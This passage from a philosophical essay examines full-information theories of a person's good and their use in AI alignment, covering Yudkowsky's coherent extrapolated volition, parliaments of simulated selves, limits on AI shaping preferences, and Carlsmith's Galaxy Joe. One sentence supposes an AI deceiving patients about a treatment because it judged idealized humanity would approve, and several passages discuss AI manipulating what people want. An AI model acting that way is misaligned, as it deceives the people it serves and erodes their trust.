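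They therefore let the buyer consult the market again about whether to buy, and then again about that purchase, down to some fixed depth. The buyer has to keep the information it buys at each step. In another example, someone can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. The buyer consults a third seller only about which of these facts to buy, and that seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this last fact to choose its purchases and then forgets it, the person may end up eating rice, although boiled legumes would have been best.

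Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recommend a version in which the buyer starts with the deepest purchase, having seen every offer. The buyer then works back towards the original decision, forgetting rejected offers at each stage but keeping everything it has bought. They prove that this procedure's expected utility, calculated before anyone knows what the sellers will offer, is at least as high as that of any other procedure that bases the final decision only on purchased information.

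They also want to use such methods to train AI systems to give people the information that would serve them best. Ideally, the system would serve a person's "extrapolated volition", by which they mean what she would do if she were as smart as the AI. The mechanism they analyse falls short of this. Suppose one fact that costs little favours the better option, a second fact that costs little seems to refute the first, and refuting the second costs 100. The system then has no incentive to reveal the first fact, and the person chooses the worse option.

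The language model's case somewhat resembles the amnesia model. In both, a chooser examines many things that it can't remember when it makes some later judgement. But Sobel's informed self regains all her memories before she decides what she wants, whereas the language model decides while it still remembers the offers and never regains its memories of the rejected ones. The language model also learns only from descriptions, as in the report model.

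The bigger difference is that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the buyer a single utility function, which stays the same before, during and after the inspection. They also assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities. Within that framework, being better informed can only mean estimating better what will satisfy the same utilities. Sobel, Rosati and Loeb had doubted whether a person's concerns could stay the same while she learned so much, and it's debatable whether people have anything like a fixed utility function. Actual language models only approximate the buyer this framework assumes. Rahaman and colleagues found biases that led their buyers to behave irrationally, though asking a model to stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who worried about the cost often improved its choices.

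Forgetting would not protect Ines from a decision made with changed values. If a copy of her spent the week with the naturalist, made a decision and then lost all memory of the visit, the original Ines would never come to love wildflowers, but the copy's decision would still stand. If the copy came to love wildflowers before deciding, it would order the seed, and Ines would have a field worth 1 to her instead of 5.

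## Replacing a person's beliefs: coherent extrapolated volition

When Ines sends her neighbour for the weather forecast, the neighbour learns which summer is coming and plants what Ines would have planted had she known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should do something similar for all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes strongly agreed and leave options open where they didn't.

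In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is to have box B. Someone who handed over box A and saw no problem wouldn't be helping him. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ so little from the actual Fred that people just say Fred wants box B, without mentioning the hypothetical Fred.

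Correct information is only part of the proposal. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. It predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred hasn't learned anything new about Steve. This correction follows Fred's own wish to be a better person.

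Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation partly by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, but he might need a long education and much argument before the verdict on Steve seemed obvious. At the greatest distances, he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people acting for one another should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, because they predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives.

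Yudkowsky allowed an AI to go further, but suggested that distant selves should find it easier to forbid things than to command them. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a better reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He demoted this rule to an optional extra in the same essay because he worried it would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

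### Swapping the beliefs and running the model again

In a 2013 comment on the article by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky described a mechanism for the "knew more" part. He wanted a procedure that a computer could carry out or at least approximate. A chess programmer, for example, has to supply a test for a won position and then a way of searching for moves that lead to one, because telling the program to make wise and well-informed moves is no use.

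In his procedure, the AI watches a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. An accurate model of the woman with the glass of bleach predicts that she will drink it. The AI then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes about the world, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that she would choose water.

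Fred's case shows what changes when the AI's beliefs replace his. Suppose he values the diamond at 10 and an empty box at 0, and is 80 per cent confident that the diamond is in box A. The AI puts the chance at 1 per cent.

With Fred's beliefs: box A = 0.8 × 10 = 8, box B = 0.2 × 10 = 2

With the AI's beliefs: box A = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, box B = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Fred's probabilities change but his utilities stay fixed, as they do for the agent in Good's theorem, so he has good reason to accept the new answer.

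Separating a person's values from their beliefs is hard because we can't tell from a decision which part of it came from a belief. Fred might ask for box A because he wants the diamond and wrongly thinks it's there, or because he collects empty boxes and correctly thinks the diamond is in B. In the second case, he will still want box A if the AI gives him its own beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann. Even if researchers favour simple models of human decisions, they can't use observation to rule out absurd interpretations, such as that people systematically choose what they want least.

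The AI could ask Fred, and Yudkowsky imagined that it might even have a complete readout of his brain. But a readout would separate Fred's values from his beliefs only if his brain kept them apart. A woman who prays every morning may do it to please God, or because she loves the quiet half-hour, and she may never have had a reason to ask herself which. If the AI believes that there is no God, replacing her beliefs with its own could end the praying in the first case but not in the second. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of a person to be messy, and thought that extracting consistent values from it would take more than one simple replacement of beliefs.

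The procedure has a different problem when the person doesn't know what a life is like. The AI may know that Mara would rate the fishing village at 70 if she lived there. It can add this to her beliefs as a fact about her future reactions, but then her present values have to settle how much a future reaction is worth, and she may have no view. Or it can replace her present rating of the village with 70, but that changes her values as well as her beliefs. Both methods use the same knowledge, so the phrase "if she knew more" doesn't determine which one the AI should use.

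Yudkowsky recognised in 2004 that some learning is on a different scale from finding out where a diamond is. He imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would probably give different answers. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Some of his present wishes still apply directly, though. For example, he could object to an AI filling the solar system with paperclips without knowing what a solar system is.

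### Estimating a person's good instead of defining it

Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether the objections to ideal advisors also apply to this proposal. An AI might have to work out, at least roughly, what individual people would wish before it could work out what humanity would wish. The improved version of one person looks much like Railton's A+.

They distinguish an idealized agent from an extrapolated one. An idealized agent has certain perfections, such as infinite speed of thought, however she came by them. An extrapolated agent is what the actual person would become after certain changes, and she needn't be perfect in any respect. Fred after a year of evening classes is an extrapolated Fred. His history connects him to the original Fred, so someone could trace the steps and see where his wishes changed. The history also brings back Railton's worry that the order of learning might affect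 the result.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 also treat the proposal as a way to estimate what is good for people, and an estimate needn't meet the standards of a definition. The AI uses the estimate to decide what sort of superintelligence to create, so that people end up in what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". A partial ranking of lives might be enough for that.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 don't say what the estimate is an estimate of, though. Yudkowsky's essay makes this omission harder to set aside. He writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more and had the other improvements, "and call it the right answer", which sounds like a definition. If it is, there is no further fact about which of two disagreeing extrapolated Freds is right, and Sobel's objections keep most of their force.

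Whether those objections succeed also depends on how the AI extrapolates a person's volition. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare a single self who lives many lives under amnesia with a parliament of selves.

| Sobel's objection | Single self with amnesia | Parliament of selves |
|---|---|---|
| A person's informed selves at different times may conflict | Applies | Voting and trading combine their views |
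| A remembered life may seem very different from the same life as she lived it | Applies | Doesn't arise, because no member undergoes amnesia |
| The process may drive the informed self mad | Applies | Doesn't arise from amnesia, though some lives may drive members mad |
| The informed self may judge the person better off dead | Applies | May still apply |

### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 adapt the parliament from an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of a person that start from different ages and develop along different paths. It gives some of them seats, and they vote on her choices and trade with one another. A version of Mara who is a musician might vote for a house in the fishing village if the versions who live there agree to let Mara tour every summer. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would consider themselves better informed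 about their values if they knew what their own parliaments had decided.

But no member has the experience needed to compare all the lives. If Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from experience, the villagers have to judge touring by what the musicians tell them. They may vote down the summer tours because they imagine being lonely, when a single season on the road would have changed their minds. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that such mistakes might rule out a definition of what is good for Mara. An estimate of what is good for her could still work if the members know enough between them.

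The result also depends heavily on who gets a seat. If people mostly come to prefer the lives they have led, and Mara becomes a villager on 60 of 100 simulated paths and a musician on 40, village life wins by 60 to 40. That vote reflects which life she was likely to end up with, which isn't much help in deciding which one she should choose. The AI could instead give one seat to each kind of life, but the result would depend on how it sorts them. If it counts village life with a boat and village life without one as two kinds, village life wins again, by two seats to one.

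Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane. They also worry that simulations accurate enough to be useful might be moral agents, to whom their creators would have responsibilities. One reader of their article asked why a parliament should settle what is good for one person when nobody accepts that it settles what is good for many. This is a good question because a vote can be a fair way to handle a disagreement even if the majority is wrong.

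The objection that the parliament handles least well is that an informed self might think the person better off dead. Yudkowsky suspected that this objection comes from a known inconsistency in human judgement, that people typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. A life worth 60 is a gain of 10 to someone whose life is worth 50, but to someone used to a life worth 90 it is a loss of 30 that feels like 60 to 75. The AI would have to remove this inconsistency anyway to get coherent preferences out of its model. An informed self without the inconsistency would judge the person's life by how good it is, and would know that she would experience improvements as gains.

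This would help if the informed self's low opinion of ordinary life came only from the contrast. But an informed self might sincerely conclude that any life without advanced mathematics is barely worth living, and removing its aversion to losses wouldn't change that view.

### Heroin and the desires of a future self

Sobel claims that only someone who has led certain lives can judge them. Yudkowsky answers that experience can also make someone a worse judge. If he were a heroin addict, he would know what heroin is like and think taking it an excellent idea. He wants an AI to evaluate the experiences ahead by his current values, including how much he now cares about fulfilling desires he may acquire. It shouldn't treat the strength of his future craving as a reason to give him heroin. He contrasts this approach with "direct empathy", in which the AI gives a future self's impulses as much weight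 in today's decision as that self would.

The difference comes down to a weight:

value of a future = *p* + *w* × *f*

Here *p* is what the future is worth by the person's present values, leaving aside any new desires, *f* is the value the future self would place on fulfilling those desires, and *w* is how much the present self cares about fulfilling them. Suppose that for heroin *p* is −50 and *f* is 90. Direct empathy sets *w* at 1, which gives −50 + 90 = 40, so the AI should supply the heroin. If Yudkowsky's present self gives such cravings a weight of only 0.1, the result is −50 + 9 = −41.

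Parenthood can have the same structure. If the costs and benefits Nadia can list total −10, and fulfilling her later desires as a mother would be worth 60 to her then, giving those desires a weight of 0.1 makes the overall value −4, and a weight of 0.5 makes it 20. An AI following Yudkowsky's rule would therefore need different weights for different desires. Nadia can probably supply them, because she would be pleased at the thought of loving a child and appalled at the thought of needing a drug. This resembles Pettigrew's weighting of present and future selves, except that Nadia's present self sets the weight for each kind of desire.

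Yudkowsky's rule protects people well from changes they already have good reason to fear, but it is less attractive when their present values are the problem. In 2004, Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He asked, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" Judging every later change by people's present values comes close to giving the past that veto.

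He raised the question because programmers might want to check the AI's plans before starting it. They could appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was wise, since he expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today.

A six-month-old baby is an even harder case for a rule based on present values. Yudkowsky observes that the idea that babies should become adults comes from their genes and parents, not from the baby's mind. An AI that extrapolated only what it found in that mind might produce a very capable infant. To produce an adult, it would have to use a standard from outside the baby's mind.

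The 2004 proposal allows values to change. People often wish they were better, so the AI can follow changes they would already welcome in general terms, as it does with Fred's hatred of Steve. It also models how people would influence one another as they grew up together, including through moral argument. A good argument that changes a slaveholder's mind works partly by appealing to some things he already cares about, whereas heroin could give almost anybody a craving regardless of what they care about.

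Twenty years in a convent could change a sociable woman's values in a way that falls somewhere between persuading her with an argument and giving her a drug. As a nun, she may have discovered something about silence that she had missed before, or she may just have got used to it. Her values before entering the convent would be a good guide if she knew which of these had happened, but finding out could change them.

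### Proposals that stop short of full extrapolation

Some recent proposals are based on Yudkowsky's distrust of people's immediate wants but don't involve working out what those people would want after such large changes. Tan and colleagues recommend following informed preferences "where possible". For general-purpose assistants, they want the people affected to agree on what a good assistant should do.

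In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that Yudkowsky's standard is still what humanity would want, so using it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose a floor that preferences can't override. The AI aims at competence, meaning it actually solves the user's problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Above that floor, it adapts to people's different values.

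Yudkowsky's proposal already includes part of this floor, because an AI must be accurate and competent to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But the proposal doesn't guarantee honesty. For example, patients may keep to a treatment better if they are too confident in it, and the AI would deceive them if it thought idealized humanity would approve. Kazeev and Phan rule out such deception, whatever people would want on reflection.

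An honest advisor of this sort can correct a person's beliefs and leave her to find out what she then wants, so it needn't act for a hypothetical self. But it can still influence what she comes to want, because Kazeev and Phan allow it to choose the framing, emphasis and timing of information, as an honest doctor does. As with Velleman's climber, two accurate pictures of the same risk may move her in opposite directions, and a rule against lying doesn't determine which one the advisor should use. The floor also relies on a modest extrapolation, since Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to have, even though they often reward flattery in the moment.

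Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They regard Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner, but don't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Users and communities would keep control of the goals, and a user could authorise a system to help align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals. Laukkonen and colleagues compare this to hiring a lawyer or doctor, whose judgement the client trusts while keeping the final choice.

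This would suit Pettigrew's Giang, who already wants to be less serious. But if he used such a system for ten years, it might change his goals as well as help him pursue them. If it did, his renewed consent would be weaker evidence that the changes were good for him, because the system would have helped to shape the person giving it.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is mainly about this influence. They argue that people form their preferences partly through using technology, so any AI that someone uses for years will affect what she wants. Like Yudkowsky, they represent beliefs and preferences separately, but in their model both can change at every step in response to the AI. They limit these changes in several ways. The AI mustn't be expected to worsen the factual errors behind a person's preferences, and she mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by the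 preferences she has at the end of the period.

That second limit would permit heroin if the addict was satisfied. Kanwal and Tran therefore also restrict how far the AI may move a person's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, teaching by a human tutor. If *g*(*t*) is the gap between the expected preferences in the two cases at time *t*, the restriction is:

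*g*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every time *t*, and the sum of all the gaps ≤ *B*

Suppose an AI raises Ines's utility for wildflowers by 1 a month compared with the baseline. After three months the gaps have been 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits its size. If *δ* is 2, Ines exceeds the limit in the third month, even though the gap never grew by more than 1 a month. The sum also counts lasting changes more heavily than brief ones. A shift of 1 that lasts a year adds 12 to the sum, while a shift of 6 that disappears after a month adds only 6. That seems backwards if the lasting change came from learning something.

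The size of a change in someone's preferences is also a poor guide to whether it is an improvement. An AI that corrects a man's belief in a prophet's false date for the end of the world may change his preferences much more than one that tricks him into wanting expensive shoes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the underlying problem, saying that people have to make further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable for harms such as addiction.

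Kanwal and Tran also discuss a test from Carroll and colleagues that is meant to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences. An AI may follow a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences in the model. Ines's week with the naturalist would fail this test because it is a loss by her present utilities, even though she would later be glad of it. Kanwal and Tran expect that the test would often recommend doing nothing.

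### Advice that shares a person's values but not her decision

An AI that corrected a person's beliefs but kept her values might recommend something she wouldn't have chosen, for reasons she cares about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people respond to similar advice. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to fill in a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight everyday dilemmas.

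In one dilemma, a person has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant scored higher on caring about others than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision her values favoured. She then read replies from three AI advisors and chose which one she would want to ask about a similar decision. The table below shows the replies she would read, and the last column gives each advisor's share of choices across all participants and dilemmas.

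| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches her decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that she cares about her friend | 31% |
| Matches only her decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens her reputation | 29% |
| Matches only her values | Stay at home | Caring for her friend also means not overextending herself | 40% |

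Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own decision when it starts from what they care about. But participants may simply have picked an advisor who agreed with them. Only one of the three advisors recommended the other option, and, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, a questionnaire about values is an imperfect guide to what someone would decide. If participants chose this way and preferred the other option in 40 per cent of cases, the advisor recommending it would get 40 per cent of the choices and the other two would share 60 per cent.

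The other two advisors split 60 per cent almost equally, so there is no clear sign that reasons mattered when the recommendation was the same. A fourth advisor, recommending the other option based on the other value, would have helped test this explanation. The researchers had prepared such replies, but each participant saw only three. None of the advisors relied on better information than the participant had, so the study didn't test how people respond when an AI corrects their beliefs.

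The participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would recommend. The preference for the advisor that had shared only their values weakened, and no advisor was clearly ahead. Participants chose no advisor in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult it, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, but drafting involved different ones. All the choices were hypothetical. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that acts, and these participants were least willing to give an advisor that role, even though one of the three had matched both their values and the decision those values favoured.

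## An incomprehensible informed self: Carlsmith's Galaxy Joe

The participants in Park and colleagues' study could at least understand the reasons their advisors gave, but in *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers an advisor whose reasons no human could follow. He thinks a fully informed person would need a memory and powers of thought vastly beyond any human's, though philosophers often write as if an ordinary person would need only a few modest improvements. He therefore imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

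Galaxy Joe describes his ideal world to the original Joe. In it, enormously complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, although he says it's a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe gravely warns him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake.

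The example concerns more than Joe's own good, since he might want the puppies to be happy for their sake. Carlsmith examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that something has value relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. Full-information theories usually apply the same idea to well-being. The words "and because" exclude views like Railton's, on which the informed self's wishes only reveal what is good.

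Rosati's ideal advisor seemed to have no settled character from which to prefer one life to another. Galaxy Joe knows what he wants, but Joe has to decide whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or become an alien who merely started out as Joe. Galaxy Joe's facts are all correct, so checking them won't help. Neither will his confidence, since he would be just as confident if he had gone astray. He could offer to enlarge Joe's mind until the patterns of light made sense, but Joe is asking whether to trust the results of that treatment.

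Internalism about a person's good doesn't clearly rule out that the patterns of light are good for Joe. Railton wrote, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to think that what is valuable for him might fail to engage him. But Railton requires only that it would engage him if he were rational or aware. Galaxy Joe is Joe as he would be if he were aware of everything, and the patterns engage Galaxy Joe completely.

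### A machine whose values are written down

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot. Clippy's programmers reserved part of its design for its utility function and wrote an instruction to maximize paperclips there. After Clippy learns any amount of chemistry and economics, an engineer can check whether the instruction is still there. If it is, learning has changed what Clippy does but not what it values. The engineer could give Clippy a mind the size of a galaxy and know that it would still want paperclips.

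Carlsmith assumes that people have nothing like Clippy's written instruction. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so nobody can replace the beliefs and keep the values fixed, as extrapolated volition seems to require. Idealizing subjectivists hope to derive from this tangle a coherent set of values that can do for a person what the instruction does for Clippy.

But they can't use the engineer's test. To find out whether becoming Galaxy Joe preserved Joe's values, someone would have to compare Joe's values with Galaxy Joe's. On this view, Joe's real values are whatever he would have after the right idealization. If becoming Galaxy Joe is that idealization, the two sets of values match automatically, even if Galaxy Joe wants to eat as many bricks as possible. Joe could instead compare Galaxy Joe's values with his own present attitudes. But he turned to idealization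 because those attitudes might be mistaken, so a difference could be a correction.

The test therefore works for Clippy, but it is of little use there, because we can learn what is valuable relative to Clippy by reading the instruction, without imagining an informed Clippy.

Joe also can't judge a procedure by the accuracy of its results, as someone could judge Enoch's watch if the time didn't depend on it. In a later essay, *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith compares the situation to drawing a map without a territory. If an inquiry's end point is true just because the inquiry ends there, the inquiry could veer off towards maximizing bricks, and continuing in that direction would make it the right direction.

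In practice Joe isn't quite so helpless. If he has hated cruelty for as long as he can remember and Galaxy Joe tortures puppies for fun, he has good reason to think that something went wrong. But he is then treating his present hatred of cruelty as part of the standard, so Galaxy Joe's judgment is no longer final.

### The novel that turns readers into egoists

Information can also change people in ways that are much easier to imagine. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Oskar, an invented altruist, spends his weekends driving old people to hospital. He learns that the novel would convert him too. After reading it, he would say it had shown him a more compelling way to live, but now he considers it a kind of brainwashing. A theory that requires full information seems to imply that his informed self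 has read the novel.

Carlsmith considers whether we might separate insight from manipulation by asking if the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a fiery speaker could have convinced Oskar of anything, Oskar has little reason to trust his new conviction. By the same test, a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide which kind of barley Ines will love is manipulating her.

One problem is that the test rules out too much. People become attached to their hometowns and families, and most would have become just as attached to different ones, but few would call those attachments brainwashing. People usually distrust such influences because they don't track the truth, but idealizing subjectivists believe there is no independent truth here to track.

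The test also fails to flag the novel, which might affect readers because of what it says. If the author had used the same skill to praise helping the old, readers might have put the book down after a chapter. So the test gives Oskar no reason to distrust the book, even though the book may be exploiting some weakness in how people think.

The novel's effect on Oskar does violate London and Mohseni's reflection principle, because he can predict which way it will change him. But this shows only that the altruist and the egoist disagree. The egoist can reply that Oskar is missing something he could learn only by reading the book. For Carlsmith, accurately forecasting the change doesn't settle whether it would be an improvement.

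A machine that produces bliss raises a similar difficulty. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine affects their brains much as travel or love does, only more strongly. They may have become addicted, or they may have discovered how good the experience is. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, which builds on Carlsmith's essay, Lukas Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up everything else they value for more of it. They might feel as if a moral argument had convinced them, but from outside it looks like something has gone wrong.

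Carlsmith still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2026. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he describes the current understanding of manipulation as quite undeveloped. He treats direct brainwashing as an obvious case, but emotional rhetoric as often less clear. He is concerned with AI systems that could predict people's responses very accurately. Such a system might predict that a person would approve of some form of influence if it were described one way and object if it were described another way. The system couldn't find out what she considers manipulative just by asking, because its choice of description would influence her answer.

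### Choosing how to idealize

To say which informed Oskar counts, we have to choose a procedure. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose one: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if idealized.

#### The same procedure for everyone

Full information is the most natural procedure to impose on everybody. Carlsmith suspects that some of its appeal comes from cases in which people are simply mistaken about means. In one example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Learning the truth plainly helps Alfred, because he was trying to make a conscious animal happy.

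Giovanni, by contrast, holds three opinions that conflict. He thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit when the money could save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can learn every fact about suits and drowning without learning which opinion to give up.

A better argument for full information is that someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. That seems a good reason for her to stop collecting facts, but it doesn't settle how she should respond to them. If Hume was right that people can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, then she can't do so even with all the facts.

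Giovanni also has to decide how to weigh his judgements about particular cases against simple general principles. Scientists may prefer simple theories because they expect the truth to be simple, but Giovanni doesn't have that reason if there is no independent truth about value. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for seeking consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth in a moral theory presupposes moral realism, broadly the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If Zhao is right, even the demand that Giovanni be consistent needs another defence.

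Full information may also produce a being whose wishes have no authority for the original person. Someone deciding whether to euthanize her dog wouldn't normally ask what the dog would want if it had a mind the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith asks why humans should be different. One answer is that a person, unlike a dog, can want to be better informed and can understand some of what that would involve. This gives some authority to an Oskar who has read more books, but much less to Galaxy Joe.

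#### The person's own choice of procedure

The theorist could let each person's present attitudes determine the procedure. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her colleague to fail and wishes that she didn't. If her idealized self is the person she wants to be, that self lacks the sadistic desire. But the two desires conflict, and the theorist has to explain why Harriet's wish to be rid of the sadistic desire should override it. Beaulieu's point that ideals are motives doesn't explain why this ideal should outrank her other motives.

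People may also disagree with themselves about how to reflect. Harriet might trust her calm judgement on some days and her gut feelings on others. She can't settle this by appealing to her preferred procedure, just as a club divided over its voting rules can't settle the matter by voting under the best rules.

Even someone with no such doubts may have chosen a bad procedure. The man who has spent thirty years preparing for the end of the world might want to hear only facts the prophet has checked. If his actual attitudes determine the procedure, his informed self may never learn that the predicted date is wrong.

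#### The procedure an idealized person would choose

A theorist who says that the man wouldn't favour this procedure if he knew more is appealing to the man's idealized attitudes, and must then say which idealization produces them. Carlsmith compares this to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would select.

If the theorist accepted any procedure that the resulting person would choose again, nearly every effective form of brainwashing would qualify. A woman brainwashed into wanting to maximize paperclips would be glad it had happened, because otherwise she would have made fewer paperclips.

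Another possibility is to stop the process at some point. Ten copies of Joe could think for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would approve after thinking about them for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and says it feels like a game of naming the largest number. This needn't bother someone who only wants good advice, but in a definition of value the stopping point could help determine what is valuable.

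### Different routes to full information

People often acquire their values by accident. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes friends with libertarians. An informed self eventually has all the experiences that anyone could have had, but his values might still depend on their order, such as whether he met Suzy last.

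Gloor imagines a person investigating this with simulated copies of herself. One copy might read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before discovering LessWrong, and another afterwards. If the copies ended up with very different convictions and nothing about the person favoured one result, Gloor would call her values under-defined. The person's choices in designing the experiment could also affect its result. Years of solitary reflection might make a copy lonely, but a copy with friends around might adopt their opinions or try to impress them.

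In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Richard Ngo objects that there is no canonical idealized version of a person. He adds that even if there were one, appealing to it would only defer the question, because the idealized self might accept his arguments and change her mind about how precise morality can be.

The different routes might still converge, which would remove the problem of order but wouldn't show that the informed selves had discovered anything. If the novel is powerful enough, Oskar will become an egoist whether he reads it first or last. Carlsmith considers the possibility that every version of himself succumbs to some harmful idea on the way to full information. He doubts that an idealizing subjectivist can call this a mistake, since on that view the attitudes shared by all the informed selves determine what is valuable.

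Partial agreement among Carlsmith's possible informed selves may be enough for many purposes. He expects the plausible ones to disagree about a good deal, but he expects none of them to torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can conclude that those would be mistakes for him. However, some way of altering his brain would produce an enthusiastic brick-eater. When he calls that self implausible, he rejects the procedure that would produce it, presumably on the basis of what he values now.

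Oskar already has convictions, and if he gives them up to follow whichever informed self the procedure happens to produce, he loses something that matters to him now. Gloor accepts something close to the claim that people lose nothing by deferring to their informed selves if every moral view seems to them an arbitrary choice. They gain a standard if those selves converge, and otherwise no answer was better than any other.

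### The authority of hypothetical selves

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only the authority we give them. A person can still be mistaken about how to get what she already values. But what she would want under certain conditions is just another fact about her, and she has to decide how to respond to it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks his friend could simply reject that self and the parts of his own character that would lead to it.

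Becoming fully informed would not always spare a person the choice, either. Suppose she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has that information, she should do whatever she decides she should do, which doesn't help her decide. At some point she has to choose without copying anyone. Carlsmith allows that a theory based on desires may avoid this circle, because desires can arise without a decision. Most full-information theories are based on desires, so this argument is weaker against them than the others are.

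Carlsmith still consults hypothetical selves. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and sees other people's lives vividly, but is not much more intelligent than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. His trust gradually fades when he imagines the ghost copying itself, building a civilization and becoming incomprehensible.

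This is a sensible way to use an advisor but a poor definition of a person's good, because people can apparently be wrong about whom to trust. If Oskar read the novel on a dull afternoon and decided to treat the resulting egoist as his authority, it would be strange if that decision alone made an egoist's life good for him. Carlsmith says he has not worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary without conforming to a standard.

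Moral realists would look for a standard that doesn't depend on Oskar. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that this wouldn't be enough, because knowing as a matter of fact what one ought to do doesn't settle what to do. A realist can say that someone who knows what she ought to do and still hesitates is irrational. Even so, she would face a question like Joe's about why these independent truths should guide her.

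The best reply to Carlsmith is probably to let a person's own idealized self set the standard for her good, but to limit how far that self can differ from her. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes a modest ideal self, which is the current self with greater imaginative acquaintance or more coherent values. He also asks whether a person could come to recognize that self's authority by deliberating, or only through a nonrational conversion. He uses this distinction to examine when others may interfere with someone for his own good, but it could also help to define that good.

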